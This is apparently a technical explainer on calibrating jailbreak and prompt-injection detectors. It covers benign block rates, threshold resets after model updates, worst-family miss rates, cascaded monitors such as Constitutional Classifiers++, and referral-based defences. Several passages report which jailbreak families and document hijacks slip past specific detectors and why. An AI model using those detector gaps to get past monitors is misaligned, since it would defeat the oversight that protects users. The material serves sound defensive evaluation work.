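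The direct count does about as well as the estimate and doesn't assume a bell curve, so an operator with plenty of stored prompts may as well use it. The count is unreliable with few prompts, because a 1% threshold leaves only two of 200 above it, and one more or fewer changes the measured rate by half. The estimate uses all 200 scores, and Shire and Kim found, as they had predicted, that with 200 prompts it separated damaging changes from harmless ones better than the count. But the estimate did badly on some individual updates. For Qwen2.5, it missed about two thirds of the few layers where the block rate had doubled or halved.

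### Resetting the threshold

After scoring its benign prompts with the new model, the operator can use those scores to choose a new threshold. Shire and Kim tested this with the 1,000 stored calibration prompts and with 1,000 fresh benign prompts from the same source.

Another method uses unlabelled traffic. The operator finds the old threshold's rank among the old model's scores and puts the new threshold at the same rank among the new model's scores. If 14 of 1,000 prompts scored above the old threshold, 14 will score above the new one.

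The table gives the average benign block rate after each repair in the nine first-phase cases, all with a 1% target. The repair in the last two rows keeps the threshold and instead recalculates the averages and spreads that the probe uses to standardize activations.

| Repair | Prompts used | Benign block rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Stored benign prompts | 0.98–1.02% |
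| Reset the threshold | Fresh benign prompts | 0.96–1.02% |
| Keep the threshold's rank | Traffic with 1% harmful prompts before and after | 0.98–1.09% |
| Keep the threshold's rank | Traffic whose harmful share rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12–0.31% |
| Restandardize the activations | Half harmful, half benign | 1.01–1.71% |
| Restandardize the activations | Traffic with 1% harmful prompts | 4.7–24.4% |

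Keeping the threshold at the same rank works only while the share of harmful prompts stays the same. When that share rises, harmful prompts fill more of the places above the threshold, so the threshold has to move up. When the share rose from 1% to 5%, the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

Restandardizing on ordinary traffic was worse than no repair in eight of the nine cases, probably because the probe's original averages came from a set that was half harmful. Replacing them with averages from mostly benign traffic raises the score of a typical benign prompt, because the probe then treats it as halfway between benign and harmful. Contaminated reference prompts can also undo a repair, so an operator has to control which prompts go into the reference set.

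Resetting the threshold on benign prompts is the simplest of these repairs and comes closest to the target, but the narrow ranges in the table are averages over many resets. A single reset on 1,000 prompts would typically miss the 1% target by about 0.3 percentage points. An operator who wants a guarantee has to leave the same margin as for any new threshold. The stored prompts also have to resemble current benign traffic.

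A threshold set on fewer benign prompts tends to miss its target block rate by more. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reset a probe's threshold after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 benign prompts and a 5% target, and measured block rates between 4% and 9% on other prompts. Sampling error alone could produce this spread. Resetting the threshold raised the lowest accuracy from 50%, which is no better than guessing on a balanced test, to only 59.5%. A new threshold doesn't change how the probe ranks prompts, so it can't restore accuracy if fine-tuning has made that ranking poor.

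Resetting the threshold also restores the target block rate but not necessarily the old detection rate. Before the Mistral base-to-instruct update, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts. After the update, it caught 79.1% at the old threshold, which now blocked 15% of benign prompts, and 35.1% at the reset threshold.

Duan proposed repairing the activations instead. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a map from the new model's activations to approximations of the old ones, so that the old probe still applies. It repaired all 111 failing cases in the experiment. A case counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose back above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried two versions of such a map and found that the AUROC held up in every case. With the old threshold, though, the benign block rate missed its target by more than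 a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase cases under the first version, and in six under the second. An operator who realigns the activations therefore still has to measure the block rate, and will often have to reset the threshold.

### Recalibrating every threshold at each release

Text classifiers have a similar problem when their developers retrain them, which they often do to keep up with new attacks. A company may also use several thresholds on one score, for example one that blocks 0.1% of benign inputs and another that alerts a reviewer to 1% of them. Resetting each threshold by hand in every system that uses the score is error-prone.

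*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026), a paper from Cisco AI Defense, avoids this by giving the released score a fixed meaning. A calibrated score of 0.3 always corresponds to a 1% benign block rate, 0.5 to 0.1%, and 0.7 to 0.01%. At each release, the developer runs benign inputs through the new detector and sorts their raw scores. The k-th highest of n scores marks a block rate of about k ÷ n, with a small correction for the finite sample. The method interpolates between these points across the whole range and builds a table that converts raw scores to calibrated ones. The developer ships this table with the detector, so a system set to block at 0.5 can keep that setting.

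Berlin tested this on a credit card fraud detector, fitting the table on 59,706 legitimate payments and checking it on another 139,315. At targets of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the measured rates were 10.05%, 1.02% and 0.1005%. At a target of 0.01%, the measured rate was 0.0093%, but only 13 payments scored above that threshold, so the 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 0.016%.

The paper's figures for this last target are also inconsistent. It reports that 24 of the payments used for fitting share the highest score, so the lowest possible rate above zero on that set would be 0.04%, but it gives a rate of 0.01% on the same payments. This inconsistency doesn't affect the results at the looser targets.

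Berlin tested one detector and did not compare successive releases. Refitting the table for each release should keep the calibrated score's meaning the same, provided the benign inputs are numerous and representative enough. Berlin estimates that measuring a block rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 6,400 benign inputs if the rate is 1% and 64,000 if it is 0.1%.

The fixed scale applies only to benign inputs. A retrained detector that catches half as many attacks as its predecessor could still block 0.1% of benign inputs at a score of 0.5, and the calibrated score would not show the loss. Berlin leaves detecting that loss to a separate comparison of detection rates at the same block rate, which requires labelled attacks.

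## Whether a low average miss rate means attacks are caught

Comparing two detectors' detection rates requires a set of labelled attacks, and the result depends on which attacks it contains. A miss rate of 10% could mean that a tenth of every kind of attack gets through, or that the detector always catches nine of ten equally common kinds and never catches the tenth. An attacker who discovers the tenth kind will always get past the detector.

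### The average and the worst family

Divide the attacks into K families, where each family is a group of attacks that use the same general method. Let m_j be the share of family j that passes the detector, and let w_j be that family's share of all attacks. The miss rate in the earlier sections is an average,

average miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_K m_K.

The alternative is to look at the family that gets through most often,

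worst-family miss rate = the largest of m₁, m₂, …, m_K.

An operator can minimize either the average miss rate or the worst-family miss rate while keeping the benign block rate at or below α. The average is the better measure if its weights match the mix of attack families the service will receive. But the weights usually come from whoever assembled the test set, and attackers can change the mix by switching to a family that gets past the detector. If they all switch to the family the detector misses most often, the share of attacks that gets through is the worst-family miss rate.

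With a single detector, both objectives lead to the same threshold, because lowering a threshold never lets more attacks of any family through. With two detectors, the objectives can favor different ones, even if both detectors block the same share of benign inputs, such as 1%.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Family 1 missed | 2% | 30% |
| Family 2 missed | 50% | 30% |
| Average, if the families are equally common | 26% | 30% |
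| Worst family | 50% | 30% |

Detector A has the lower average miss rate, but detector B has the lower miss rate on its worst attack family. If family 2 made up more than about 58% of attacks, B would have the lower average too. An operator who picks B to guard against the worst family therefore makes the same choice as one who expects family 2 to exceed that share.

This equivalence holds more generally. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Maximin criterion* defines a maximin test as the one with the greatest minimum power among tests of the same size. Here, that is the detector with the highest worst-family detection rate at a given benign block rate. Ketz, McCloskey and Scherer (2025), in *Numerical Analysis of Test Optimality*, prove that, for a finite list of alternatives, such a test also maximizes average power under some set of weights. Their theorem is about a test's advantage over an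 existing test, and the ordinary maximin test is the special case where the existing test never rejects. The weights fall only on the families that the chosen detector catches least often, so maximizing the worst-family detection rate amounts to maximizing the average rate under a pessimistic guess about the mix of attacks.

### Families that good detectors miss

Tehabsim and colleagues, whose results on benign inputs appear above, tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, plus windowed perplexity, against twelve jailbreak families on four chat models. The table shows the share of attacks MTK caught in five of those families, with thresholds set on real users' prompts and a 5% budget. AUROC is in brackets.

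| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% (0.942) | 0.2% (0.918) | 100% (0.981) | 2.6% (0.850) |
| Zulu | 3.4% (0.902) | 75.2% (0.975) | 68.8% (0.958) | 10.8% (0.866) |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% (0.969) | 95.6% (0.984) | 10.8% (0.925) | 74.4% (0.961) |
| DrAttack | 58.4% (0.922) | 86.2% (0.960) | 12.4% (0.928) | 78.8% (0.957) |
| PAIR | 76.8% (0.936) | 82.8% (0.956) | 90.6% (0.977) | 72.6% (0.939) |
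| Average of all twelve | 57.0% (0.935) | 74.2% (0.962) | 60.8% (0.943) | 55.4% (0.912) |

On Llama-3, MTK has its highest average detection rate but catches only one of the 500 SAA prompts while blocking 3.2% of benign prompts. Its AUROC on SAA is 0.918, so a typical SAA prompt scores higher than about nine in ten benign prompts, but hardly any score as high as the top 3%. If benign and SAA scores followed bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, MTK would have caught about 55% of the SAA prompts at that block rate.

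The SAA prompts in this test all contain the same request, so the detector might have been failing only on that topic. Tehabsim and colleagues checked this by building 850 SAA prompts with different requests. MTK caught 11% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna.

A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks are caught. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts when it blocked 5.4% of the benign test prompts, and it caught all of the SAA prompts when it blocked 7.6%. A threshold that blocked 11 more of the 500 benign prompts would therefore have caught 443 more attacks. A different calibration sample could have produced a very different detection rate for SAA on Llama-2. On Llama-3, the misses were much less sensitive to the sample.

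The other internal detectors have similar gaps. At the 5% budget, 11 of the 16 detector–model pairs caught less than a fifth of the prompts in at least one family of 50 or more, despite an AUROC of at least 0.85 for that family. Leaving out SAA only reduces the count to nine, and eight of those pairs have this problem with Zulu.

Two detectors with similar average catch rates can differ greatly on a single attack family. On Llama-2, the linear probe caught 70.5% of attacks on average and GradSafe caught 69.7%, but the probe caught 0.2% of SAA prompts and GradSafe caught 81.2%. An operator comparing averages would choose the probe by less than a percentage point, but one comparing each detector's worst attack family would choose GradSafe, unless GradSafe missed some other family almost completely.

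When at most 1% of benign prompts could be blocked, no internal detector had an average catch rate above 41.6%, and 13 of the 16 detector-model pairs caught no SAA prompts. Under the same limit, windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, despite an average AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.60. An operator could run perplexity alongside an internal detector, allow each to use half of the limit, and block anything that either one flags. The combined benign block rate would stay within the limit, and the operator would probably catch SAA, the family that internal detectors miss most often, on those three models. The internal detector would catch fewer attacks from other families because its threshold would have to be stricter.

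### Changing the reference data

Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts that resembled SAA attacks but did not appear in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They reset the threshold each time to meet the 5% budget and averaged the results over three reference sets, so the starting figures differ from those in the previous table.

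| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA caught, original references | 4.0% | 0.2% | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| SAA caught, control | 0.0% | 0.2% | 35.7% | 0.9% |
| SAA caught, SAA-like references | 70.6% | 100% | 32.4% | 100% |
| Other eleven families, original references | 61.0% | 78.5% | 47.2% | 56.3% |
| Other eleven families, control | 55.5% | 78.9% | 41.7% | 55.9% |
| Other eleven families, SAA-like references | 56.4% | 72.7% | 9.5% | 49.2% |

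On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new references raised SAA detection from about 1% or less to 100%, but average detection of the other families fell by six or seven percentage points. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell by about five points, but it fell as much in the control, so the SAA-like prompts probably weren't responsible. On Mistral, the change made detection worse for SAA and far worse for everything else.

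On Llama-3, the change raises the average over all twelve families only from 72% to 75%. An operator who patches a detector after a newly reported attack therefore has to retest every family, because a test of the new attack alone would miss the losses on other families, and the average would hide most of the gain.

Detection can depend even on the random choice of reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's reference prompts for Mistral and kept the test prompts fixed, SAA detection ranged from 0% to 100%. The 100% in the first table comes from the random seed supplied with MTK, but the median across 50 seeds was about 30%. The supplied seeds had the highest average AUROC of the seeds tried on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but results from those seeds are a poor guide to what another user would get.

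### Frozen thresholds and new attacks

An operator can also set a threshold on one kind of input and keep it when attackers switch to another. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas tested this with three released prompt-injection detectors (ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2) and a language model acting as judge. Unlike the judges described earlier, this one gave a continuous score, taken from the probability it assigned to answering "Yes". Biswas set each threshold to block 1% of 399 ordinary prompts and kept it for the other tests.

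The table gives the miss rate for each kind of attack, with the block rate on comparable benign inputs in brackets. Hijacks are instructions in a document that change what the model does without containing harmful content.

| Detector | Direct injections | Scams and misinformation in documents | Hijacks in documents | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 55% (1.0%) | 65% (39.7%) | 69% (39.7%) | 14% (1.3%) |
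| Prompt-Guard-2, 86 million parameters | 53% (1.0%) | 22% (14.5%) | 69% (14.5%) | 1% (16.6%) |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22 million parameters | 84% (1.0%) | 90% (2.7%) | 97% (2.7%) | 8% (19.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 31% (1.0%) | 47% (0.1%) | 81% (0.1%) | 8% (8.8%) |

The larger Prompt-Guard-2 misses 1% of jailbreaks and 69% of hijacks, so a tester could get almost any average between those figures by changing the mix of attacks. The average in this test is 30%. The model also reaches its low miss rate on jailbreaks while blocking nearly 17% of benign inputs, far over the limit.

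The three released detectors would have missed more of the attacks in documents if they had kept to the limit on blocked harmless documents. When Biswas reset their thresholds to block 1% of the harmless documents, ProtectAI-v2 missed 99% of hijacks, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 96%, and the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 missed all of them.

### Ranking failures and threshold failures

A detector can miss a family of attacks because it scores them no higher than benign inputs, or because it scores them higher but still below the threshold. ProtectAI-v2 misses hijacks for the first reason. Its AUROC on hijacks is 0.42, so a random hijack is more likely to score below a random harmless document than above it, and no threshold can catch most hijacks without blocking a large share of harmless documents. The linear probe on Llama-3 is nearly as poor at ranking SAA, with an AUROC of 0.586.

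MTK on Llama-3 ranks SAA prompts well overall, so Tehabsim and colleagues class its misses as operating-point (threshold) failures. But real users' benign prompts make up most of the top of the ranking, so the threshold isn't set wrongly. To catch SAA prompts, the operator has to block more benign prompts or improve the ranking of the highest-scoring inputs.

The judge's threshold is too high for hijacks. The judge blocks only 0.1% of harmless documents when the budget allows 1%, so the operator can lower the threshold and stay within the limit. The judge's AUROC of 0.909 for hijacks, which Biswas cites in calling this purely a calibration failure, doesn't show how many hijacks a lower threshold would catch. MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA prompts on Llama-3 and caught almost none of them. Measuring the miss rate on hijacks with the threshold set to block 1% of harmless documents would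 show how many the judge can catch within the limit.

### How confidently detectors miss attacks

Biswas also measured how safe the detectors rated the attacks they missed. If p is the score, read as the probability of an attack, then

severity = the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks.

A severity near 1 means the detector scored the missed attacks as almost certainly safe. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever a detector had enough misses to measure it, although miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%.

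Much of this follows from the thresholds. A missed attack has to score below the threshold τ, so severity can't be lower than 1 − τ. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 has a threshold of 0.004, so its severity is above 0.996 whatever attacks it faces. Biswas acknowledges this but adds that the average missed attack scored between a half and a thirtieth of the threshold, so the misses weren't mostly borderline. However, about 99% of ordinary prompts also score below these thresholds, so even 0.004 is an unusually high score for the larger Prompt-Guard-2.

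The severity result does show that an operator can't find the missed attacks by reviewing inputs with scores around 0.5. It also shows why a detector's overall calibration error can be misleading. For scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an error of 0.06 over all inputs but 0.91 over the attacks alone. The overall error is low because harmless documents greatly outnumber attacks. The high error on attacks doesn't prove that the detector is poorly calibrated, since a perfectly calibrated detector that couldn't separate the two classes would also give rare attacks low scores.

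Biswas ran the document attacks on two small open models that had no other defense, and the attacks that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught. Among attacks that ProtectAI-v2 or the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed, 38% to 44% succeeded, compared with 37% to 46% of those they caught.

### Whether the worst family should decide

The worst-family miss rate is unreliable when families are small. One of the twelve families in the jailbreak tests has only 19 prompts, and MTK caught seven of them on Mistral. The 95% interval for the true detection rate runs from about 16% to 62%. Picking the worst of several noisy measurements also exaggerates the worst family's miss rate. If a detector truly missed 30% of attacks in each of twelve families, and a tester had 19 prompts from each, the worst measured miss rate would average about 48%.

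The attack family that gets past a detector most often may do little harm. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried attacks in low-resource languages, including Zulu, on three small open models. The attacks worked in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. In 31 of 50 Vicuna answers that the researchers read, the model had just translated the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues didn't validate their judge against human labels, and a more capable model might understand these languages well enough to give dangerous answers. But an operator of one of these small models might gain very little by choosing a detector mainly for its performance on Zulu.

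Multiplying each family's miss rate by the chance that a missed attack works would give a better measure. A family that the detector misses 97% of the time but that works only 3% of the time when missed succeeds in 2.9% of attempts, while one that is missed 40% of the time and then works half the time succeeds in 20%. But these success rates are hard to measure. Tehabsim and colleagues checked HarmBench's labels and found that only three of 40 answers labelled harmful would help somebody cause harm. Low success rates also offer limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 50 undisguised requests 100 times each, and their judge counted half of the requests as successful.

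Minimizing the worst-family miss rate sometimes doesn't help the operator choose. At the 1% budget, the 13 pairs that caught no SAA prompts all have a worst-family miss rate of 100%, whether they catch 1% or 42% of attacks on average. A more useful rule is to minimize the average miss rate while capping the rate for each family that could do serious harm. If no detector meets the caps, the operator knows which family needs a second detector.

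### Attacks missing from the test

Both objectives depend on how the tester divides attacks into families. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on all but one of 17 prompt collections and tested them on the one left out. At the default threshold, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught about 70% of plainly harmful requests. It caught 91% of those from AdvBench and 43% of those from HarmBench, the two collections in that category. A tester who treated the two as one family would report a miss rate of 30%, while one who separated them would report a worst-family miss rate of 57%.

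Fomin's results also show how much a detector's performance can depend on training on similar data. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same collections, and 0.912 when the test collection was new. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of attacks on AI agents, without having been trained on them, but the equivalent probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

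A detector can do much better on new families when its task is narrow. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions to a model. The researchers left out each of four attack families in turn during training, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the omitted family, with no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, which may make them easier to recognize than twelve families of jailbreaks that could be used to request anything.

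None of these tests shows how well a detector would work against attackers who study it and adapt. Fomin cites work in which such attackers got past twelve recent defenses.

An operator can also monitor for new attack families. The monitor in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* compares the ten most recent attack prompts in a stream with each known family and raises an alarm if no family fits for three steps in a row. It detected 46% of new sources, and a version that uses the stream's whole history detected 65%. With either version added, an existing detector stopped 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked. But the monitor tests for novelty rather than harm, so an unfamiliar group of harmless users might also set it off. The operator would have to count any resulting blocks against the benign-block budget.

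## Whether a flagged input has to be blocked

A flagged benign input counts against the limit only if the system blocks it. In the earlier sections, a single threshold usually decided whether an input was blocked, so the operator had to set it high enough to let nearly all harmless inputs through, and many attacks passed too. An operator who can check a suspicious input again before deciding can flag far more inputs without exceeding the limit, because most harmless ones will pass the second check and get a normal answer.

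### Three actions and two thresholds

With two thresholds, the system passes inputs that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one, and runs a further check on the rest. The budget then covers benign inputs blocked outright plus those blocked after the check.

The expected-cost rule shows how wide the middle band should be. Suppose a check costs C_check and always gives the right answer. For an input with probability p of being an attack, checking is then cheaper than either passing or blocking when

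C_check ÷ C_miss < p < 1 − C_check ÷ C_fp.

If a miss is 99 times as bad as blocking a benign input, and a check is a tenth as bad as blocking one, the operator should check any input whose chance of being an attack is between 0.1% and 90%. Without the check, it would block everything above 1%. This range narrows as the harm from a check increases, and it disappears when a check is almost as bad as blocking a benign input. The range is also narrower if checks make mistakes.

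### How rates multiply through a cascade

In a cascade, a cheap detector scores every input and escalates the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate detector. Kramár and colleagues paired their probes with a language-model judge in this way. Let the first stage escalate a share f₁ of benign inputs and d₁ of attacks, and let the second stage block a share f₂ of the benign inputs that reach it and d₂ of the attacks that reach it. If only the second stage can block,

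benign block rate = f₁ × f₂

detection rate = d₁ × d₂.

Suppose the first stage escalates 10% of benign inputs and 98% of attacks, and the second stage blocks 1% of the benign inputs and 90% of the attacks it receives. Together they block 0.1% of benign inputs and 88% of attacks. In the service from the earlier sections, the second stage would check about 100,000 benign inputs a day and block 999 of them. Of the 1,000 attacks, the first stage would miss 20 and the second would miss 98.

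The operator has to measure f₂ and d₂ on escalated inputs. Multiplying the two detectors' rates on all traffic assumes that their mistakes are independent, but both may well flag a harmless question about nerve agents. Suppose the second detector would block 0.1% of benign inputs if it scored everything. Behind a first stage that escalates 10% of them, independence would give a final rate of 0.01%, but if the first stage escalates every benign input that the second would block, the rate stays at 0.1%. The final rate can't exceed 0.1%, so an operator can stay within the limit by setting the second threshold as if that detector scored all traffic.

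The second stage never receives the attacks that the first stage doesn't escalate. If the first stage escalates none of the attacks in one family, the cascade catches none of them, however good the second detector is. This could happen even if the first stage escalates 98% of attacks on average, because the missing 2% could all belong to one family.

### Choosing both thresholds

If the first detector costs c₁ per input, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of traffic, then

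computing cost per input = c₁ + e × c₂.

A computing budget therefore limits e, which is close to f₁ when attacks are rare. For a given f₁, the block budget limits f₂ to α ÷ f₁.

The table shows how this works for two detectors with normally distributed scores when at most 0.1% of benign inputs may be blocked. Benign scores follow N(0,1) for both detectors. Attack scores follow N(2,1) for the first detector, which takes little compute, and N(4,1) for the second. The detectors make independent errors.

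| Benign inputs escalated | Attacks escalated | Escalated benign inputs blocked | Escalated attacks blocked | All attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 2% | 97% | 62% |
| 10% | 76% | 1% | 95% | 73% |
| 30% | 93% | 0.33% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 98% | 0.2% | 87% | 85% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 82% | 82% |

The first detector alone would catch 14% of attacks with the same budget. Escalating a tenth of benign inputs to the second detector raises that to 73%. Escalating half of them catches more attacks than running the second detector on every input, because the first detector clears some benign inputs that the second would have blocked. This advantage would shrink if the two detectors tended to make the same mistakes.

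For each lower threshold that the computing budget allows, the operator can set the upper threshold to use up the block budget, then choose the pair that catches the most attacks. This requires labelled attacks, which setting a single threshold does not. An operator without them can use the whole computing budget and set both thresholds from benign inputs, but may escalate more inputs than is useful.

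The finite-sample guarantees still apply if the lower threshold is fixed on other data. The cascade then behaves like a single detector that gives the lowest possible score to every input the first stage lets through, so the umbrella algorithm can set the upper threshold.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers also had two thresholds, but either classifier could block. One scored the user's message and the other the model's answer. An attack therefore has to get past both, while benign blocks from the two classifiers add up. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried combinations of thresholds in *Constitutional Classifiers* and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping the whole system's false positives within set limits. On multi-turn WildChat conversations, for example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the unguarded model's false-positive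 rate.

### The cascade in Constitutional Classifiers++

Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic published in January 2026, replaced that arrangement with a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues first built one from two language-model classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second. They set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal tests, and the second stage's so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat if it scored everything. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the computation because it had to process all the traffic.

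The final system uses an activation probe as the first stage instead. The probe scores the conversation while the model writes its answer. Its score is a running average over tokens, so a single odd word is unlikely to trigger an escalation. When the score crosses the lower threshold, an exchange classifier reads the user's message and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores:

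final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit,

where a logit is the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. If the probe puts that chance at 88% (a logit of 2) and the classifier puts it at 2% (a logit of about −4), the combined score is about −0.7, or 33%.

Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on attack data were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. At the same flag rate on WildChat, the two together let through fewer attacks than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this experiment using the test data, which favours the combination, but equal weights did nearly as well.

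During the silent run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Blocking every escalated query would have caused about 110 times as many refusals as blocking only those the full system flagged.

The final system also uses 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation, while a single exchange classifier on all traffic uses 150% as much. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The cascade accounts for only part of the saving, because a newer model and better engineering had already cut the second-stage classifier's compute to about a third.

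### What the 0.05% and 0.38% refusal rates count

Anthropic reports an 87% drop from 0.38% for the original classifiers to 0.05%, but the two rates measure different things. The two papers also give several other figures for the older design.

| Rate | System | What the rate counts | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 2025 prototype | Claude.ai traffic refused | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
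| 1.74% | Improved 2025 classifiers | False positives on Claude.ai traffic | The same four |
| 0.38% | Improved 2025 classifiers | Added refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Chemical weapons only |
| 0.073% | Older design, as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | Production traffic refused | All four |
| 0.05% | Constitutional Classifiers++ | Production queries flagged | All four |

The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over a model without classifiers, so unlike the 0.05%, it leaves out requests that the model would have refused anyway. It also counts conversations, which can contain several queries. It amounts to about 19 conversations out of 5,000, so with sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 0.2% to 0.6%.

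Refusals fell by about a third between the last two rows. The two intermediate systems in the 2026 paper, the single exchange classifier and the cascade of two classifiers, refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. Cunningham and colleagues tested these systems with different models, so this comparison isn't exact either. Comparing the new system with the 1.74% figure would instead suggest a drop of 97%. The new system clearly refuses very little, but we can't tell from these figures how much less it refuses than the old one.

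Anthropic's summary describes both rates as refusals of harmless queries, but the 0.05% also includes blocked attacks. If 0.02% of queries were attacks and the system caught 90% of them, blocked attacks would account for 0.018 percentage points, leaving a benign block rate of about 0.032%.

### Whether a referral counts as a block

The usual error rates assume two actions, so they don't fit systems with three. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show how much this matters by auditing their own defence for models connected to outside tools. The defence passes each input, blocks it or refers it to a person. The table gives its decisions on their 5,000 test inputs.

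| | Passed | Referred | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,521 benign inputs | 1,343 | 155 | 23 |
| 3,479 attacks | 182 | 3,269 | 28 |

If referrals count as blocks, the benign block rate is 11.70% and recall is 94.77%. If they count as passes, the benign block rate falls to 1.51% and recall to 0.80%. Reporting the 1.51% block rate with the 94.77% recall would assume a reviewer who never makes a mistake. A reviewer who caught 90% of the referred attacks and wrongly blocked 5% of the referred benign inputs would produce a benign block rate of about 2.0% and recall of about 85%.

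The system sent 68.5% of the test inputs to a reviewer, mostly because 70% of the test inputs were attacks. It sent about 10% of the benign ones. At the same rates, the service with a million inputs a day would send reviewers about 102,000 benign inputs and 940 attacks. If each took a minute to read, the operator would need over 200 full-time reviewers.

The 1.51% is also weak evidence about the detector's threshold, because all 23 benign blocks came from a guard meant for the output of outside tools. The system instead ran this guard on the first 100 characters of each input. The guard reacted mainly to words such as "password", and one of the blocked inputs was a question about resetting a forgotten password.

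Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also tried a version in which a local Llama 3 model reviewed about a third of the inputs before any person did. This cut the share of inputs left for people to review from 68.5% to 38.6%, but raised the share of benign inputs blocked without human review from 1.51% to 4.73%. The model could block a referred input, but the system ignored all 93 of its recommendations to allow one. A second check can reduce benign blocks only if the system acts on its decisions to allow inputs.

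### Reading a threshold from a latency or safety budget

An operator may find it easier to say how long users can wait than how many inputs to escalate. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompt-injection defence, SCOUT, that works from a time limit. For each request, a small language model predicts which of several fast detectors will be right and how long each will take. SCOUT runs the detectors predicted to be right and takes a weighted vote. If the winning side's share of the vote is below a threshold τ, SCOUT usually sends the request to a slower language-model judge.

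This single τ sets two thresholds on the vote. At τ = 0.875, SCOUT passes a request if at most 12.5% of the vote is for "attack", blocks it if at least 87.5% is, and treats anything in between as uncertain. If it predicts that the judge will be wrong, it uses the majority vote of the fast detectors instead.

Raising τ sends more requests to the judge and takes longer. Because SCOUT predicts the time for each request, it can estimate the total T(τ) without any labels. For a latency budget L, the operator chooses

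τ = the highest value for which T(τ) ≤ L.

For a safety budget, the operator chooses the lowest τ that catches the required share of attacks. Measuring that share requires labelled attacks. The table gives results on 450 test requests, 255 of them attacks.

| Setting | Attacks missed | Benign requests blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT, τ = 0.55 | 10.6% | 20.5% | 87 s |
| SCOUT, τ = 0.75 | 7.5% | 12.8% | 222 s |
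| SCOUT, τ = 0.875 | 6.3% | 7.2% | 395 s |
| GPT-4o judges every request | 11.8% | 2.1% | 656 s |

Of the three SCOUT settings, an operator with a 300-second limit would choose 0.75, and one who could accept missing at most 7% of attacks would choose 0.875. But neither way of choosing limits the share of benign requests blocked, and all three settings block more than 7% of them. An operator who can block at most 1% of benign requests couldn't use any of the three. The symmetric thresholds are part of the problem, because this operator would want much stronger agreement before blocking a request than before passing it.

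Zhang and colleagues chose 0.875 as their main setting using results on these same 450 requests, so it would probably perform somewhat worse on new ones. They didn't test against attackers who try to fool the routing itself.

### The cost of checking

Further checks relax the block budget, but harmless users still pay for them in delays. If a delay is a fraction c as bad as a block, the harm to benign users is proportional to

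benign block rate + c × share of benign inputs delayed.

If a cascade delays 10% of benign inputs and each delay does one hundredth as much harm as a block (c = 0.01), the delays do as much harm as blocking another 0.1% of benign inputs. That would double the harm from a cascade that already blocks 0.1%.

In SCOUT's test, at τ = 0.875, the judge handled 63% of benign requests and 53% of attacks, so harmless users were more likely to wait than attackers. Many of the benign requests contained instructions that could resemble an injection, so the judge might handle a smaller share of ordinary traffic. A judge call takes about 1.5 seconds, which a person chatting may hardly notice. An AI agent that made 100 benign requests like those in the test, one after another, would wait about a minute and a half in total, because about 63 of them would go to the judge.

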